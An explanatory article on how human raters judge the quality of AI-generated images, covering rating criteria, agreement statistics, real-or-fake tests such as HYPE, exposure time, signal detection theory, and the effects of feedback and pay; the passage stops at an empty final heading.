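# Human ratings of generated image quality and how the rating interface changes them

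## What a human rating of a generated image measures

An image-generating model is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Many of these models take a prompt, a short text describing the wanted picture. To find out how good the pictures are, researchers commonly ask people, called raters, to judge them. Raters may be volunteers, paid crowd workers or experts. Researchers use their judgments to compare models and to check the automatic scores that might one day replace raters.

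Two designs of image generator recur in the research. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks that train together. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives both real and generated images and outputs the probability that each is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart, and adjusts the generator so that the discriminator classifies generated images as real. A diffusion model is trained on real images with random noise added, and learns to predict the noise. To make an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps, guided by the prompt.

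Image generators are hard to score. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs can be checked against the right answer for each photograph, but countless pictures would satisfy a request for a man on a bicycle with a friend riding behind him. Training does not supply a usable score either. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) observed in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* that GANs "lack an objective function", which makes it difficult to compare one with another. A generator's training signal depends on the discriminator it trained against, so fooling a weak discriminator often may mean less than fooling a strong one occasionally.

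Some other generative models can be scored by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to real images kept out of training. But this score can stay high while the generated images are terrible. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, repeats an argument from earlier work. A mixture that draws one image in a hundred from a good model and the rest from a bad one gives any real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it. The mixture's log-likelihood is therefore at most log 100, or about 4.6, below the good model's, which is a small difference when the log-likelihood of even a small photograph runs to thousands. Yet people looking at the mixture's images would notice that ninety-nine in a hundred are bad.

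### Fidelity, alignment, aesthetics and diversity

A human rating can measure different qualities of a generated image. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 37 papers and found 20 that used human raters. Of these, 18 asked about overall quality and 14 about how well the image matched the text. The paper's own study used two criteria, fidelity (how much a generated image looks like a real photograph) and alignment (how well the image matches its prompt).

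One model can score higher on fidelity while another scores higher on alignment, as happened in this study. On a scale from 1 to 5, raters gave LAFITE, a GAN, 1.77 for fidelity and 3.73 for alignment, and they gave GLIDE, a diffusion model, 2.56 and 2.96. LAFITE's pictures looked less real but matched the prompt better. If the study had asked only for "overall quality", each rater would have had to decide how much realism to trade for alignment, and the score would have mixed the models' properties with the raters' preferences.

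Aesthetic appeal is a third quality that a rating can measure, and it can vary independently of fidelity. A watercolour of a harbour, for example, may be lovely and look nothing like a photograph. Otani and colleagues restricted their protocol to natural images and noted that artwork may call for other criteria, such as likability and aesthetics.

Diversity is a property of a set of images, so a rating of a single image can't measure it. Suppose a model generates the same excellent picture of a spaniel for every request for a dog. A rater who sees the picture once will give it full marks, and can't tell from it that the model produces no other dogs. GANs are prone to this failure, and Salimans and colleagues describe how a generator can collapse until it always produces the same output. A milder form may even raise fidelity ratings. Borji points out that a model that drops the rarer kinds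 of image and concentrates on a few typical ones generally looks better to human inspectors.

Raters therefore need to see several images at once. Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, showed raters two sets side by side and asked which varied more in a named attribute, such as the colour of the apples. They found Imagen 3 significantly more diverse than its predecessor, Imagen 2.5, although an automatic alignment score gave both models 0.9591 out of 1. A diversity rating only makes sense for models whose images are already coherent and on topic, because a model that produced random noise would never produce the same image twice.

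### From prompt to score

In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) use a framework from the social sciences that divides measurement into four stages: a loose concept, an explicit definition of it, an instrument, and the resulting scores. For human ratings, the instrument includes the raters, the guidelines they follow and the rule for combining their answers. The study by Otani and colleagues, which uses fidelity and alignment as its definitions, illustrates the steps from definition to score.

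A model's ratings depend partly on the choice of prompts. The researchers took 1,000 captions from COCO Captions, a dataset of photographs with one-sentence descriptions, and had four models generate an image for each. They did not reword the captions or select the better images, and they included the real photograph for each caption as a fifth competitor. GLIDE came last of the four models for alignment on these captions. On DrawBench, a set of 200 deliberately awkward prompts with rare words and misspellings, its alignment score was not significantly different from those of two of the other models.

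Next, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, opens a page with the picture and its caption. The designer decides how large the picture is, what else appears on the screen, and how long the picture stays visible (the exposure time). The designer also decides whether workers score one image at a time (an absolute rating) or choose between two images shown together (a paired comparison). The workers in this study gave absolute ratings.

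The worker then reads the instructions and two questions, each with five possible answers. One question asks how well the image matches the description, and the other asks about the image's quality, which the instructions explain as looking like a real image. To keep the two apart, the instructions include a picture of the man on his bicycle with his friend behind him. Some of its shapes and textures are irregular, but the instructions tell workers to count it as an exact match because everything in the caption is recognisable. The questions, instructions, answer options and layout make up the rating template. Every word of the template can change the answers, and so can the person answering. Salimans and colleagues had already noted that ratings vary with the task's set-up and the raters' motivation.

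In the last step, the researchers averaged the three workers' scores for each image, then averaged the image scores to get a score for the model. With 1,000 captions, five sources of images and three workers per image, this took 15,000 ratings. Averaging per image first makes a difference only when some images have more ratings than others, because it gives every image equal weight.

An average of this kind, called a mean opinion score, is the mean of the ratings that people give on a fixed scale, usually from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). It comes from telephony, where listeners in a quiet room graded the sound of a call. In the study just described, Stable Diffusion, the best of the four models, scored 3.09 for fidelity, while real photographs scored 4.49. The photographs' score is a more useful benchmark for the models than the maximum of 5, which evidently even real photographs do not reach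 on average.

The mean opinion score treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, though the scale only guarantees an order. Raters also tend to use the whole scale whatever they see, so an image that gets a 4 among poor ones may get a 2 among excellent ones. Telecommunication standards therefore warn against comparing scores from separate experiments unless the experiments were designed for it. The mean can also hide disagreement, since a mean of 3 can come from 60 ratings of 3 or from 30 ratings of 1 and 30 of 5. When Otani and colleagues collected 60 ratings each for some images on which earlier raters had disagreed, the ratings sometimes formed several peaks.

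### How far raters agree

The usual measure of such division in this field is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 when raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, and negative when they systematically disagree.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Image mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
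| Image A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Image B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Image C | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Image D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model's mean opinion score is 2.5. The observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two raters' scores for the same image, taken over all such pairs. Image A has differences of 1, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 6. The squares also add up to 6 for image C, and to 0 for images B and D. The total is 12 over 12 pairs, so the observed disagreement is 1.

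The disagreement expected by chance is the average squared difference across all possible pairs of the twelve scores, regardless of which image each score belongs to. The squared differences for the 66 pairs add up to 228, so the average is 3.45. Alpha is therefore 1 − 1/3.45, or 0.71.

Squaring the differences treats a 5 and a 3 as a larger disagreement than a 5 and a 4. If all unequal answers count as equal disagreements instead, 6 of the 12 pairs on the same image disagree, as do 55 of the 66 pairs in the pool, and alpha drops to 0.40. Because the same ratings can produce different alphas, an alpha is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how it counted differences.

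Alpha can also be 0 when raters appear to agree almost completely. Suppose four images of nearly equal quality get three ratings each, and eleven of the twelve ratings are 4 and the other is 3. Then 2 of the 12 pairs of ratings on the same image disagree, as do 11 of the 66 pairs in the whole pool. Both fractions are one sixth, so alpha is exactly 0. This is reasonable given alpha's purpose, because these ratings contain no dependable information about which of the four images is better.

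A common convention in the social sciences is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8. Ratings of generated images often fall well below these thresholds. Otani and colleagues obtained alphas of 0.41 for fidelity and 0.48 for alignment on the COCO captions, but only 0.13 and 0.19 on DrawBench, where the prompts and the models' failures were harder to judge. None of the papers they surveyed reported a measure of agreement. Narrower tasks can produce higher values. Albuquerque and colleagues report alphas above 0.8 for all the diversity comparisons with a named attribute.

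A comparison between models can still be sound when alpha is low, because alpha describes the reliability of single answers, while a model's score averages thousands of them. On the COCO captions, every difference between two models was statistically significant for both fidelity and alignment, even though the alphas were below 0.5.

### Reliability and validity

Agreement among raters is evidence of reliability. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes reliability, which is whether a measurement can be repeated, from validity, which is whether it is correct. Alpha measures only part of reliability. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) defines reliability as the stability of scores over time, and raters with a high alpha one afternoon may give different scores a month later.

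A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Suppose a program stores its training photographs and returns one whenever someone requests a picture. If raters see its output mixed with that of a weak GAN and are asked which images are real, they will agree almost perfectly, and a new group a month later will give the same answers. The result is a valid measure of whether the pictures look real, but it is worthless as a measure of whether the program can generate new ones, which it cannot. Borji raises this objection to human inspection in general, arguing that it may favour models that memorise their training data.

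Harvey and colleagues also warn that raters may agree with one another while misreading the concept in the same way. If the template lacked the instruction to ignore distorted shapes, three raters might all mark down the picture of the two cyclists for alignment because the bicycle looks wrong. They would agree perfectly, but their alignment scores would measure fidelity. Collecting more ratings would not help, because averaging reduces random disagreement but not an error that all the raters share.

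Validity is harder to check than reliability because abstract concepts have no agreed correct scores to compare ratings with. Wallach and colleagues recommend gathering several kinds of evidence, including whether the scores match what everyone already knows. The real photographs in the study by Otani and colleagues allow this check. If raters answering a question about fidelity had ranked the photographs below the output of a 2022 model, the question would almost certainly have been flawed.

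Another approach is to generate images with a known answer. Albuquerque and colleagues generated sets in which either the object or the attribute varied, such as one kind of flower in eight colours and eight kinds of flower all in red. If colour is the attribute of interest, the first set is more diverse. Raters comparing sets of four images matched the intended answer 30% of the time when the template asked about diversity without naming the attribute, and 82.5% of the time when it named the attribute. A rater who finds eight kinds of red flower diverse has seen the images correctly but is answering a different question from the one the researchers had in mind.

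Even when a set of images is built to have a known correct answer, that answer can be wrong. One set was supposed to show chairs in eight different materials, but every rater counted only three or four. When the researchers looked again, they saw that the chairs did look alike. The prompts had specified different materials, some of them different metals, but the images barely showed the difference.

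## Real-or-fake tests and how long the image is shown

In a real-or-fake test, raters see photographs mixed with generated images and say which are which. The researchers know where every image came from, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. The test measures fidelity by how well raters perform, so an image has high fidelity if people can't tell it from a photograph.

How often people fail to tell generated images from real ones depends on how long they can look, and an early test of GANs varied the viewing time. In *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015) introduced LAPGAN, a GAN that starts with a tiny, blurred image and adds finer detail in stages. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs of ten kinds of object, each 32 pixels wide and high. Fifteen volunteers looked at examples of the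 real photographs, then saw a random mixture of real photographs and images from a plain GAN and two versions of LAPGAN. Each image stayed on the screen for a time picked at random from 11 durations between 50 and 2,000 milliseconds. A grey mask then replaced it, and the volunteer clicked "real" or "generated".

The volunteers made about 10,000 judgements. They took LAPGAN's images for real about 40% of the time, and the plain GAN's about 10%. The paper plots these shares for each of the 44 combinations of image source and exposure time, with roughly 230 judgements per combination. That is more than enough to distinguish 40% from 10%, but not enough to say much about small differences between neighbouring exposure times.

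The mix of images complicates the results. If the four sources came up equally often, three quarters of the images were generated, so a volunteer who clicked "generated" every time would have been right 75% of the time. Other research groups made different choices, and Borji noted in a 2021 update of the earlier review that differences in interface, fees and duration often make such results difficult to replicate across publications.

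### HYPE, with and without a time limit

Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) tried to standardise the test with *HYPE* (Human Eye Perceptual Evaluation), which has a timed and an untimed version. For each model and version, they recruited 30 new Mechanical Turk workers, who had to pass a qualification test and were told after every answer whether they were right. Half of the images were photographs from the model's training data and half were generated by the model, with both halves drawn at random from pools of 5,000.

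In the timed version, a worker sees a countdown of three numbers, each shown for half a second. The image then appears, for 500 milliseconds at the start of a block, followed by four noise patterns shown for 30 milliseconds each. People keep processing an image for a moment after it disappears. The patterns interrupt this, so the worker's processing time is close to the time the image was on screen. The worker then answers "real" or "fake".

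A correct answer shortens the next exposure and a wrong one lengthens it, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. This procedure, called a staircase, comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. Each worker completes three blocks of 150 images. The researchers take the most frequent exposure time in each block, then average over blocks and workers to get the model's score. A higher score is better because it means people needed longer to recognize the model's images as fake.

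The untimed version shows each worker 50 real and 50 generated images with no time limit. Its score is the human error rate, the share of all 100 images that the worker misclassifies. Workers knew the ratio in advance, according to *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction* (Krishna, Gordon and colleagues, 2021), a later account by members of the same team. Otherwise, some might have learned it on workers' forums and answered differently from the rest.

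The researchers applied both versions to faces. They tested four GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that they reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They also tested a second version of StyleGAN, the newest of the four, trained on FFHQ, whose photographs measure 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. They tested this second StyleGAN with and without the truncation trick, a way of sampling that avoids many of the poorer images.

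| Faces | Model | Timed score (ms) | Generated images called real | Photographs called fake | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | StyleGAN, truncated | 439.4 | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% |
| CelebA | ProGAN | 363.7 | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | BEGAN | 111.1 | 6.2% | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| CelebA | WGAN-GP | 100.0 | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| FFHQ | StyleGAN, truncated | 363.2 | 28.4% | 26.8% | 27.6% |
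| FFHQ | StyleGAN, not truncated | 240.7 | 18.5% | 19.5% | 19.0% |

Both tests rank all six models in the same order. On FFHQ, both rank the truncated images higher, while FID, an automatic score, ranks them lower.

The gaps between models can change when the time limit is removed. ProGAN on CelebA and truncated StyleGAN on FFHQ have almost identical timed scores, 363.7 and 363.2 milliseconds, but with unlimited time workers made errors on 40.3% of images in the ProGAN test and 27.6% in the StyleGAN test. The number of pixels may explain this. After the first half second, workers can find little more in a face of 64 by 64 pixels, whereas in a large one they can still check the hair, teeth and earrings.

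The timed test could not separate the weakest models. For WGAN-GP, every worker's most frequent exposure time was 100 milliseconds, the minimum, and the difference between its score and BEGAN's was not statistically significant. The team couldn't go lower because web browsers don't reliably show an image for less time than that. Without a time limit, the same two models had clearly different error rates, 10.0% and 3.8%. On CIFAR-10, however, Krishna and colleagues could not separate early GANs such as BEGAN even with the untimed test, since none of them made convincing pictures.

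The untimed version is also much cheaper. A worker needs about an hour for the timed test and ten minutes for the untimed one. At about $12 an hour, scoring a model with 30 workers costs about $360 with the timed test and $60 with the untimed one. The extra $300 did not improve the ranking of models in this experiment. Only a timed test can estimate how quickly the flaws become visible, and that estimate depends on the staircase working as intended.

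### Where the staircase settles

A staircase is meant to find a threshold, which Chopin et al. (2026) describe as the stimulus intensity at which a participant is correct with a given probability, often 75%. The stimulus intensity here is the exposure time. Zhou and colleagues also target 75%, lowering the exposure time in steps of 30 milliseconds and raising it in steps of 10.

Simple arithmetic shows where such a rule settles. Let p be the probability of a correct answer at the current exposure time. The exposure time goes down with probability p and up with probability 1 − p, so on average it changes by

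(1 − p) × step up − p × step down

If this is negative, exposures get shorter, the task gets harder and p falls. If it is positive, exposures get longer and p rises. The staircase settles where the two terms are equal:

p × step down = (1 − p) × step up

p = step up ÷ (step up + step down)

With the printed steps, p = 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 25%. This can't be the threshold of a test with two answers, because someone who guesses at random is right half the time. Their display time would fall by an average of 10 milliseconds per image, from 500 to the minimum of 100 in about 40 images. A worker who was right 75% of the time would reach the minimum in about 20. Every model would therefore score about 100 milliseconds, but four of the six scored between 240 and 440.

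Swapping the steps gives 30 ÷ (30 + 10), or 75%. It also fits the paper's name for its rule, "3-up/1-down", if the name means that a step up is three times as large as a step down. The most likely explanation is therefore a mistake in the text. The exposure time might instead drop only after three correct answers in a row, since the paper describes it as going down when a worker "consistently answers correctly". In that case, p³ replaces p in the balance, and the printed steps settle at p³ = 25%, or p of about 63%.

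The later publications do not resolve the question. Two years later, Krishna and colleagues repeat the same steps and 75% figure. Zhou and colleagues' project page mentions a leaderboard and a submission guide but no code for the test. Code Maven's *StanfordHCI*, a list of 88 public code repositories from Stanford's human-computer interaction group, includes none named after HYPE.

Even with the steps swapped, the timed score for StyleGAN's CelebA faces is hard to explain. Workers with unlimited time were right on only 49.3% of the images, so no exposure time would have brought them to 75%. With steps of 30 up and 10 down, the exposure time in the timed test should have risen by about 10 milliseconds per image, reached the maximum of 1,000 after about 50 images and stayed near it. Under the three-in-a-row reading, it should also have drifted upwards. But the reported score is 439.4, below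 the starting value of 500. Perhaps the workers in the timed test were far better at the task than those in the untimed test, but nothing else in the paper suggests this. The score also lies outside its own printed 95% confidence interval, which runs from 306.7 to 400.8.

The timed scores can still rank the models, since they agree with the untimed test. However, 439 milliseconds is not a reliable estimate of how long people need to recognise a StyleGAN face.

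### Sensitivity and response bias

Human error rates are also hard to interpret because studies calculate them differently. LAPGAN's 40% is the share of generated images that volunteers called real. HYPE's untimed score also counts the photographs that workers called fake. For StyleGAN on CelebA, the first measure gives 62.2% and the second 50.7%. The workers leaned towards answering "real" for any image, calling 60.7% of the photographs real too, so the 62.2% alone does not show that the generated faces looked more real than real ones.

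Signal detection theory separates the two influences. It assumes that each image gives the rater an impression of artificiality, of varying strength, and that the rater answers "generated" when the impression passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impression for generated images and the average for real ones, and it measures how well the rater can tell them apart. Response bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

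Two percentages are enough to calculate both. The hit rate H is the share of generated images that raters call generated, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of photographs they call generated. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

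For StyleGAN on CelebA, H is 100 − 62.2 = 37.8% and F is 39.3%. Then z(H) is −0.31 and z(F) is −0.27, which gives a sensitivity of −0.04 and a bias of 0.29. The workers could not tell the generated faces from the photographs, and the positive bias means that they were reluctant to answer "generated". Zhou and colleagues interpret error rates above 50% as hyperrealism, meaning that generated images pass for real more often than photographs do. The error rate of 50.7% is no evidence of that, because its confidence interval, 48.2% to 53.1%, includes 50%. Hyperrealism may exist elsewhere, since *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites earlier work in which people judged some AI-generated faces, especially white ones, to be human more often than real faces.

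The other models on CelebA have sensitivities of 0.50 (ProGAN), 2.63 (BEGAN) and 3.68 (WGAN-GP). The bias changes with sensitivity and is −0.22 for BEGAN and −0.28 for WGAN-GP, so workers who judged images from a poor generator were slightly too ready to answer "generated". As a result, the share of generated images called real, which ranges from 1.7% to 62.2%, exaggerates the gap between good and bad models. The human error rate ranges from 3.8% to 50.7%.

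Response bias can also make a generator look worse than it is. *DF26* (2026) tested people on generated video and found that they recognised one generator's clips as fake only 25.2% of the time. The same people called real clips fake 24.0% of the time, which is the rate to expect for a perfect fake, rather than 50% or 0%. They leaned strongly towards answering "real" and identified about a quarter of the fakes by accident, so the clips were almost indistinguishable from real footage.

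When a test has equal numbers of real and generated images, a rater who can't tell them apart will get half of them wrong, whichever answer they prefer. Bias therefore doesn't affect the human error rate at zero sensitivity, but it does at higher sensitivities. For example, a rater who recognises 84% of the generated images and calls 16% of the photographs fake has an error rate of 16%. A more trusting rater who recognises 50% and calls 2.3% of the photographs fake has the same sensitivity, 2.0, but an error rate of 26%. It is therefore best to report the two kinds of error separately, as HYPE does, so that readers can calculate sensitivity and bias.

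### Longer exposures

HYPE's exposures of up to a second suited the GANs of 2019, but the flaws in images from diffusion models can take longer to find. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) put 450 images of people, generated with Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and 149 photographs on a public website. Participants saw their first five images without a time limit. For each later image, the website randomly chose a limit of 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or no limit, and told participants which.

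Participants correctly identified 72% of both the generated images and the photographs when they saw each image for 1 second, and 77% of both at 5 seconds. After that, accuracy on photographs stopped rising, but accuracy on generated images rose to 80% at 10 seconds and 82% at 20 seconds. A plausible reason is that a longer look may reveal an error in a generated image, such as a sixth finger, but no detail in a photograph proves that it is genuine.

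Accuracy on some individual images changed more than the average did. With 1 second to look, participants did no better than guessing on 43% of the generated images. With 20 seconds, that share fell to 17%. Accuracy on one image rose from 27% to 70%. Kamali and colleagues also labelled the harder images by type of flaw and compared accuracy at 1 second with accuracy at unlimited time. It rose by 18 percentage points for images with objects that could not work as drawn, such as a strap that merges into a jacket, and by 11 points for images with distorted bodies or an artificial style, such as waxy skin. A test with short exposures therefore favours a generator that makes mistakes in the background over one that makes them in faces and hands.

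Response times are a poor substitute for controlled exposure. In Pavão's (2025) online test of portraits, *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, participants could take as long as they liked, and those who answered slowly were right more often. In *DF26*, correct answers were faster, with a median time of 6.5 seconds compared with 8.7 for incorrect ones. The first result can be explained by careful people taking longer and doing better, and the second by everyone taking longer over difficult images and doing worse on them. Only randomly assigning exposure times, as Denton and colleagues and Kamali and colleagues did, shows the effect of viewing time itself.

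### How well people recognise recent images

In recent studies, people's accuracy ranges from near chance to about 85%. Pavão's 165 participants were right on 55.8% of the photographs and 51.8% of the portraits generated by Midjourney v7, which was released in 2025. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports human accuracies of 85.7% on photographs and 84.7% on generated portraits. The earlier *Seeing is not always believing* (2023) found that people recognised 66.9% of photographs and took 44.2% of generated images for real.

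| Study | Generated images recognised | Photographs called fake | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | 55.8% | 33.1% | 0.58 |
| Kamali and colleagues, 1 second | 72% | 28% | 1.17 |
| Pavão | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.19 |
| *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* | 84.7% | 14.3% | 2.09 |

The sensitivities are calculated from the published percentages using the formula above. They do not form a trend, and the last row does not show that generators got worse, because the studies used different generators, raters and photographs and selected their images differently.

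Selecting which images to test can change the result a great deal. Pavão ran every prompt several times and kept the most realistic images, reasoning that people who share such pictures do the same. Kamali and colleagues chose their 450 images from more than 3,000, and left out of the analysis any image that participants got right more than 90% of the time. To measure the effect of their selection, they ran the prompts for 39 of the chosen images at least 11 more times each and tested all 482 results. The chosen images were harder to recognise as generated than 84% of the new ones. Results from selected images therefore depend on how much effort went into the selection as well as on the quality of the generator. HYPE's random draw from 5,000 outputs is a fairer basis for comparing models, but selected images are closer to what people see online.

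Comparing generators is safer within a single set of photographs and raters. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reviews earlier studies, including one on everyday scenes such as landscapes and interiors, in which detection rates fell substantially for the more advanced generators. In the 2026 portrait study, people recognised 88.9% of the images from Google's Imagen 3 and 80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o as generated. Both generators were more than a year old when the study appeared, so these figures can't be applied to the newest ones.

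### What the test can separate near chance

When raters perform at chance on images from two generators, the real-or-fake test can't show which generator is better. Both have a sensitivity of zero, just as BEGAN and WGAN-GP tied at the minimum exposure time. Adding raters would only make the estimate of zero more precise. The generators may still differ in alignment, aesthetics or diversity, which the test doesn't measure.

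Images can differ in how often they fool people even when average accuracy is near 50%. Accuracy on individual images in Pavão's test ranged from 26% to 87%. Some of this spread is due to luck, because each of the 120 images received only about 39 answers. If every image had been equally difficult, luck alone would have produced a range of roughly 34% to 74%. The actual range is wider, so some images were more deceptive than others, and researchers can still use the test to find them.

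Raters also differ, so a group average can hide a minority who reliably see the flaws. In Kamali and colleagues' study, 34% of the people who gave at least ten answers got nine or ten of their first ten right. Guessing would have produced about 1%.

Researchers can also make the images harder to fake. Truncated StyleGAN reached chance on faces of 64 by 64 pixels, but on faces of 1,024 by 1,024 the error rate was only 27.6%, so a better model could still score much higher. The subject of the picture has a smaller effect. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, people recognised 72.7% of the generated portraits and 77.2% of the full-length figures. Accuracy did not rise steadily with the complexity of the scene, and was 73.4% for candid pictures of groups. But 16% of the portraits were among the tenth of images that were hardest to recognise, compared with 3% of the posed groups. A test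 that uses posed groups may still separate two generators that both pass with portraits, provided that raters have more than a second to look at each image.

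## Feedback, practice and pay

Raters can get better at spotting generated images, which lowers the fidelity score they give the same generator. Researchers noticed this when they first moved the real-or-fake test onto Mechanical Turk.

### The Mechanical Turk experiment of 2016

Salimans and colleagues built a web page where workers tried to tell small computer-generated pictures from real ones. In the main test, half of the pictures were CIFAR-10 photographs and half came from the team's best GAN trained on that collection. The workers classified 78.7% of the pictures correctly. The researchers got more than 95% right when they sorted the images themselves.

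They suggested that the gap may have arisen because the workers did not know what CIFAR-10 photographs look like or were not motivated enough to look closely. At 32 by 32 pixels, even the real photographs are blurry. In tests of the same model, one group had an error rate of 21.3% and the other under 5%. If both groups made their errors equally often on photographs and on generated images, their sensitivities (d′) were about 1.6 and at least 3.3.

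The page could also show workers their mistakes. The researchers write that results "change drastically" with this feedback. Workers learned from their errors and became better at pointing out flaws, so they gave a more pessimistic assessment of the model. This is plausible because a single network made all the generated images and is likely to repeat its flaws. A worker who accepts a horse with a smeared leg as real, then learns that it was generated, will look at the legs of the next horse.

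The paper does not report how much accuracy rose, how many workers saw feedback, or whether the 78.7% came from workers with feedback or without it. Zhou and colleagues quote the word "drastically" from the paper when they argue for a standard test, but they apply it to details of task design in general, while the original sentence was only about feedback.

### How close to chance is "indistinguishable"?

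The 2016 paper makes a stronger claim about MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. A caption calls the GAN's digits "completely indistinguishable" from those in the collection. Mechanical Turk workers cast 2,000 votes on which digits were real, and 52.4% of the votes were right.

Guessing would produce 1,000 correct votes on average, and the workers produced 1,048. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves such a percentage:

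√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0112, or 1.12 percentage points

The workers were therefore 2.4 ÷ 1.12, or about 2.1, standard errors above chance. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 50%, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. By the usual 5% convention, this is evidence that the workers could tell the digits apart slightly better than by guessing.

The calculation assumes that the votes were independent, but they probably were not, because some workers are better than others and each may have cast many votes. If each worker cast 20 votes, and any two votes by the same worker had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.05), or about 1.4, and the result would be only 1.5 standard errors above chance. Salimans and colleagues do not report the number of workers, so readers can't calculate the actual correction.

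The votes support the claim that these workers could hardly tell the digits apart, but "completely indistinguishable" is too strong whether or not the votes were independent. If they were, the 95% confidence interval runs from 50.2% to 54.6% and excludes chance. If they were not, the interval is wider and includes chance, but it also includes accuracies above the observed 52.4%. Workers who recognised one digit in twenty and guessed the rest would average 52.5%, almost exactly the observed figure. The researchers add that colleagues at their institution found no flaws that gave the digits away. This is useful because those colleagues probably looked harder, but the researchers give no numbers.

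### Qualification and bonuses in HYPE

Three years later, HYPE made learning and motivation fixed parts of its procedure. Before judging any model, a worker classifies 100 images, half real and half generated, without a time limit. The generated images come in equal numbers from several GANs so that workers don't learn to spot only one generator's flaws. To qualify, a worker must correctly classify at least 65% of the real images and 65% of the generated ones.

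Someone who guesses on 100 images rarely gets 65 right. The average score is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5, so 65 is three standard deviations above average. The probability of getting 65 or more is 0.18%, about 1 in 570. Zhou and colleagues put it at one in a thousand, which is closer to the probability of getting more than 65.

Their actual rule is stricter than either figure implies, because workers must pass each half separately. Someone guessing at random has a 1.6% chance of getting at least 33 of the 50 photographs right, and the same chance with the generated images. The chance of doing both is about 0.03%, or 1 in 3,700. The rule also excludes workers who answer "real" to nearly everything. A worker who correctly labels all 50 photographs but only 15 of the 50 generated images has 65 right answers and does not qualify.

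The qualification test also excludes people who try hard and still can't tell real images from generated ones. HYPE's error rates therefore describe people who can already spot a certain share of fakes, which depends on the threshold. Zhou and colleagues treat the 65% threshold as a setting that can change with the generators. With recent images, it might leave few raters, since participants in Pavão's portrait test averaged only 53.8%.

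Workers receive $1 for the qualification task and then $0.02 for each correct answer, so someone who judges 100 images in the untimed test can earn at most $2 for them. At the error rates given earlier, workers earned about $1.92 on average for judging WGAN-GP's faces and $0.99 for judging StyleGAN's small ones. The bonus encourages workers to look carefully only as long as looking carefully helps, so the incentive weakens as generators improve. When nobody can tell a generator's images from photographs, a careful worker and one who clicks at random both earn about $1, and the random clicker finishes sooner.

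Workers get feedback after each of the timed test's 450 images, so they may be much better at the task by the end than at the start. Using new workers for each model at least keeps this experience from carrying over to the next model.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest that HYPE's workers were harder to fool than those of 2016. In HYPE's untimed test, the error rates were 13.2% for WGAN-GP, 14.5% for BEGAN and 14.8% for ProGAN, all GANs from 2017. Only StyleGAN, at 23.3%, scored above the 2016 model's 21.3%. The 2017 GANs probably scored lower because screened workers with a bonus for accuracy noticed more, rather than because the images were worse, but no one has run the two tests on the same images.

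### Does feedback alone teach raters anything?

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect that Salimans and colleagues described. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) reports one of the largest, which randomly assigned 1,200 people to a control group or one of five short lessons. One lesson gave only feedback. Participants judged five real and five generated images and found out after each answer whether they were right. Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten of them generated.

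Ten rounds of feedback had no detectable effect on how well people recognised generated images. The feedback group recognised 60.0% of them and the control group 61.3%. A written list of common errors, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows, raised recognition to 68.8%, and the same list with example pictures raised it to 74.3%. A game of finding the errors and an explanation of how image generators work produced no significant gain.

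This does not refute the 2016 observation, because raters had different things to learn in the two tasks. One GAN made all the fakes on the 2016 page, so noticing a flaw in one image helped raters spot others. Geissler and colleagues used pictures from several sources, and each generated practice image showed a different kind of error. Learning to spot a saucer floating in mid-air helps little with a portrait that has odd skin. Ten practice images may also be too few for raters to improve.

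In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants who received feedback identified the AI-written text in 65.1% of cases, compared with 55.4% for those who didn't. Several people without feedback, but none with it, were consistently wrong, apparently because they followed a rule that was backwards and had no way to find out. Feedback may work the same way on images, by correcting false beliefs about what generated pictures look like as well as by revealing new flaws.

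### Better eyesight or more suspicion

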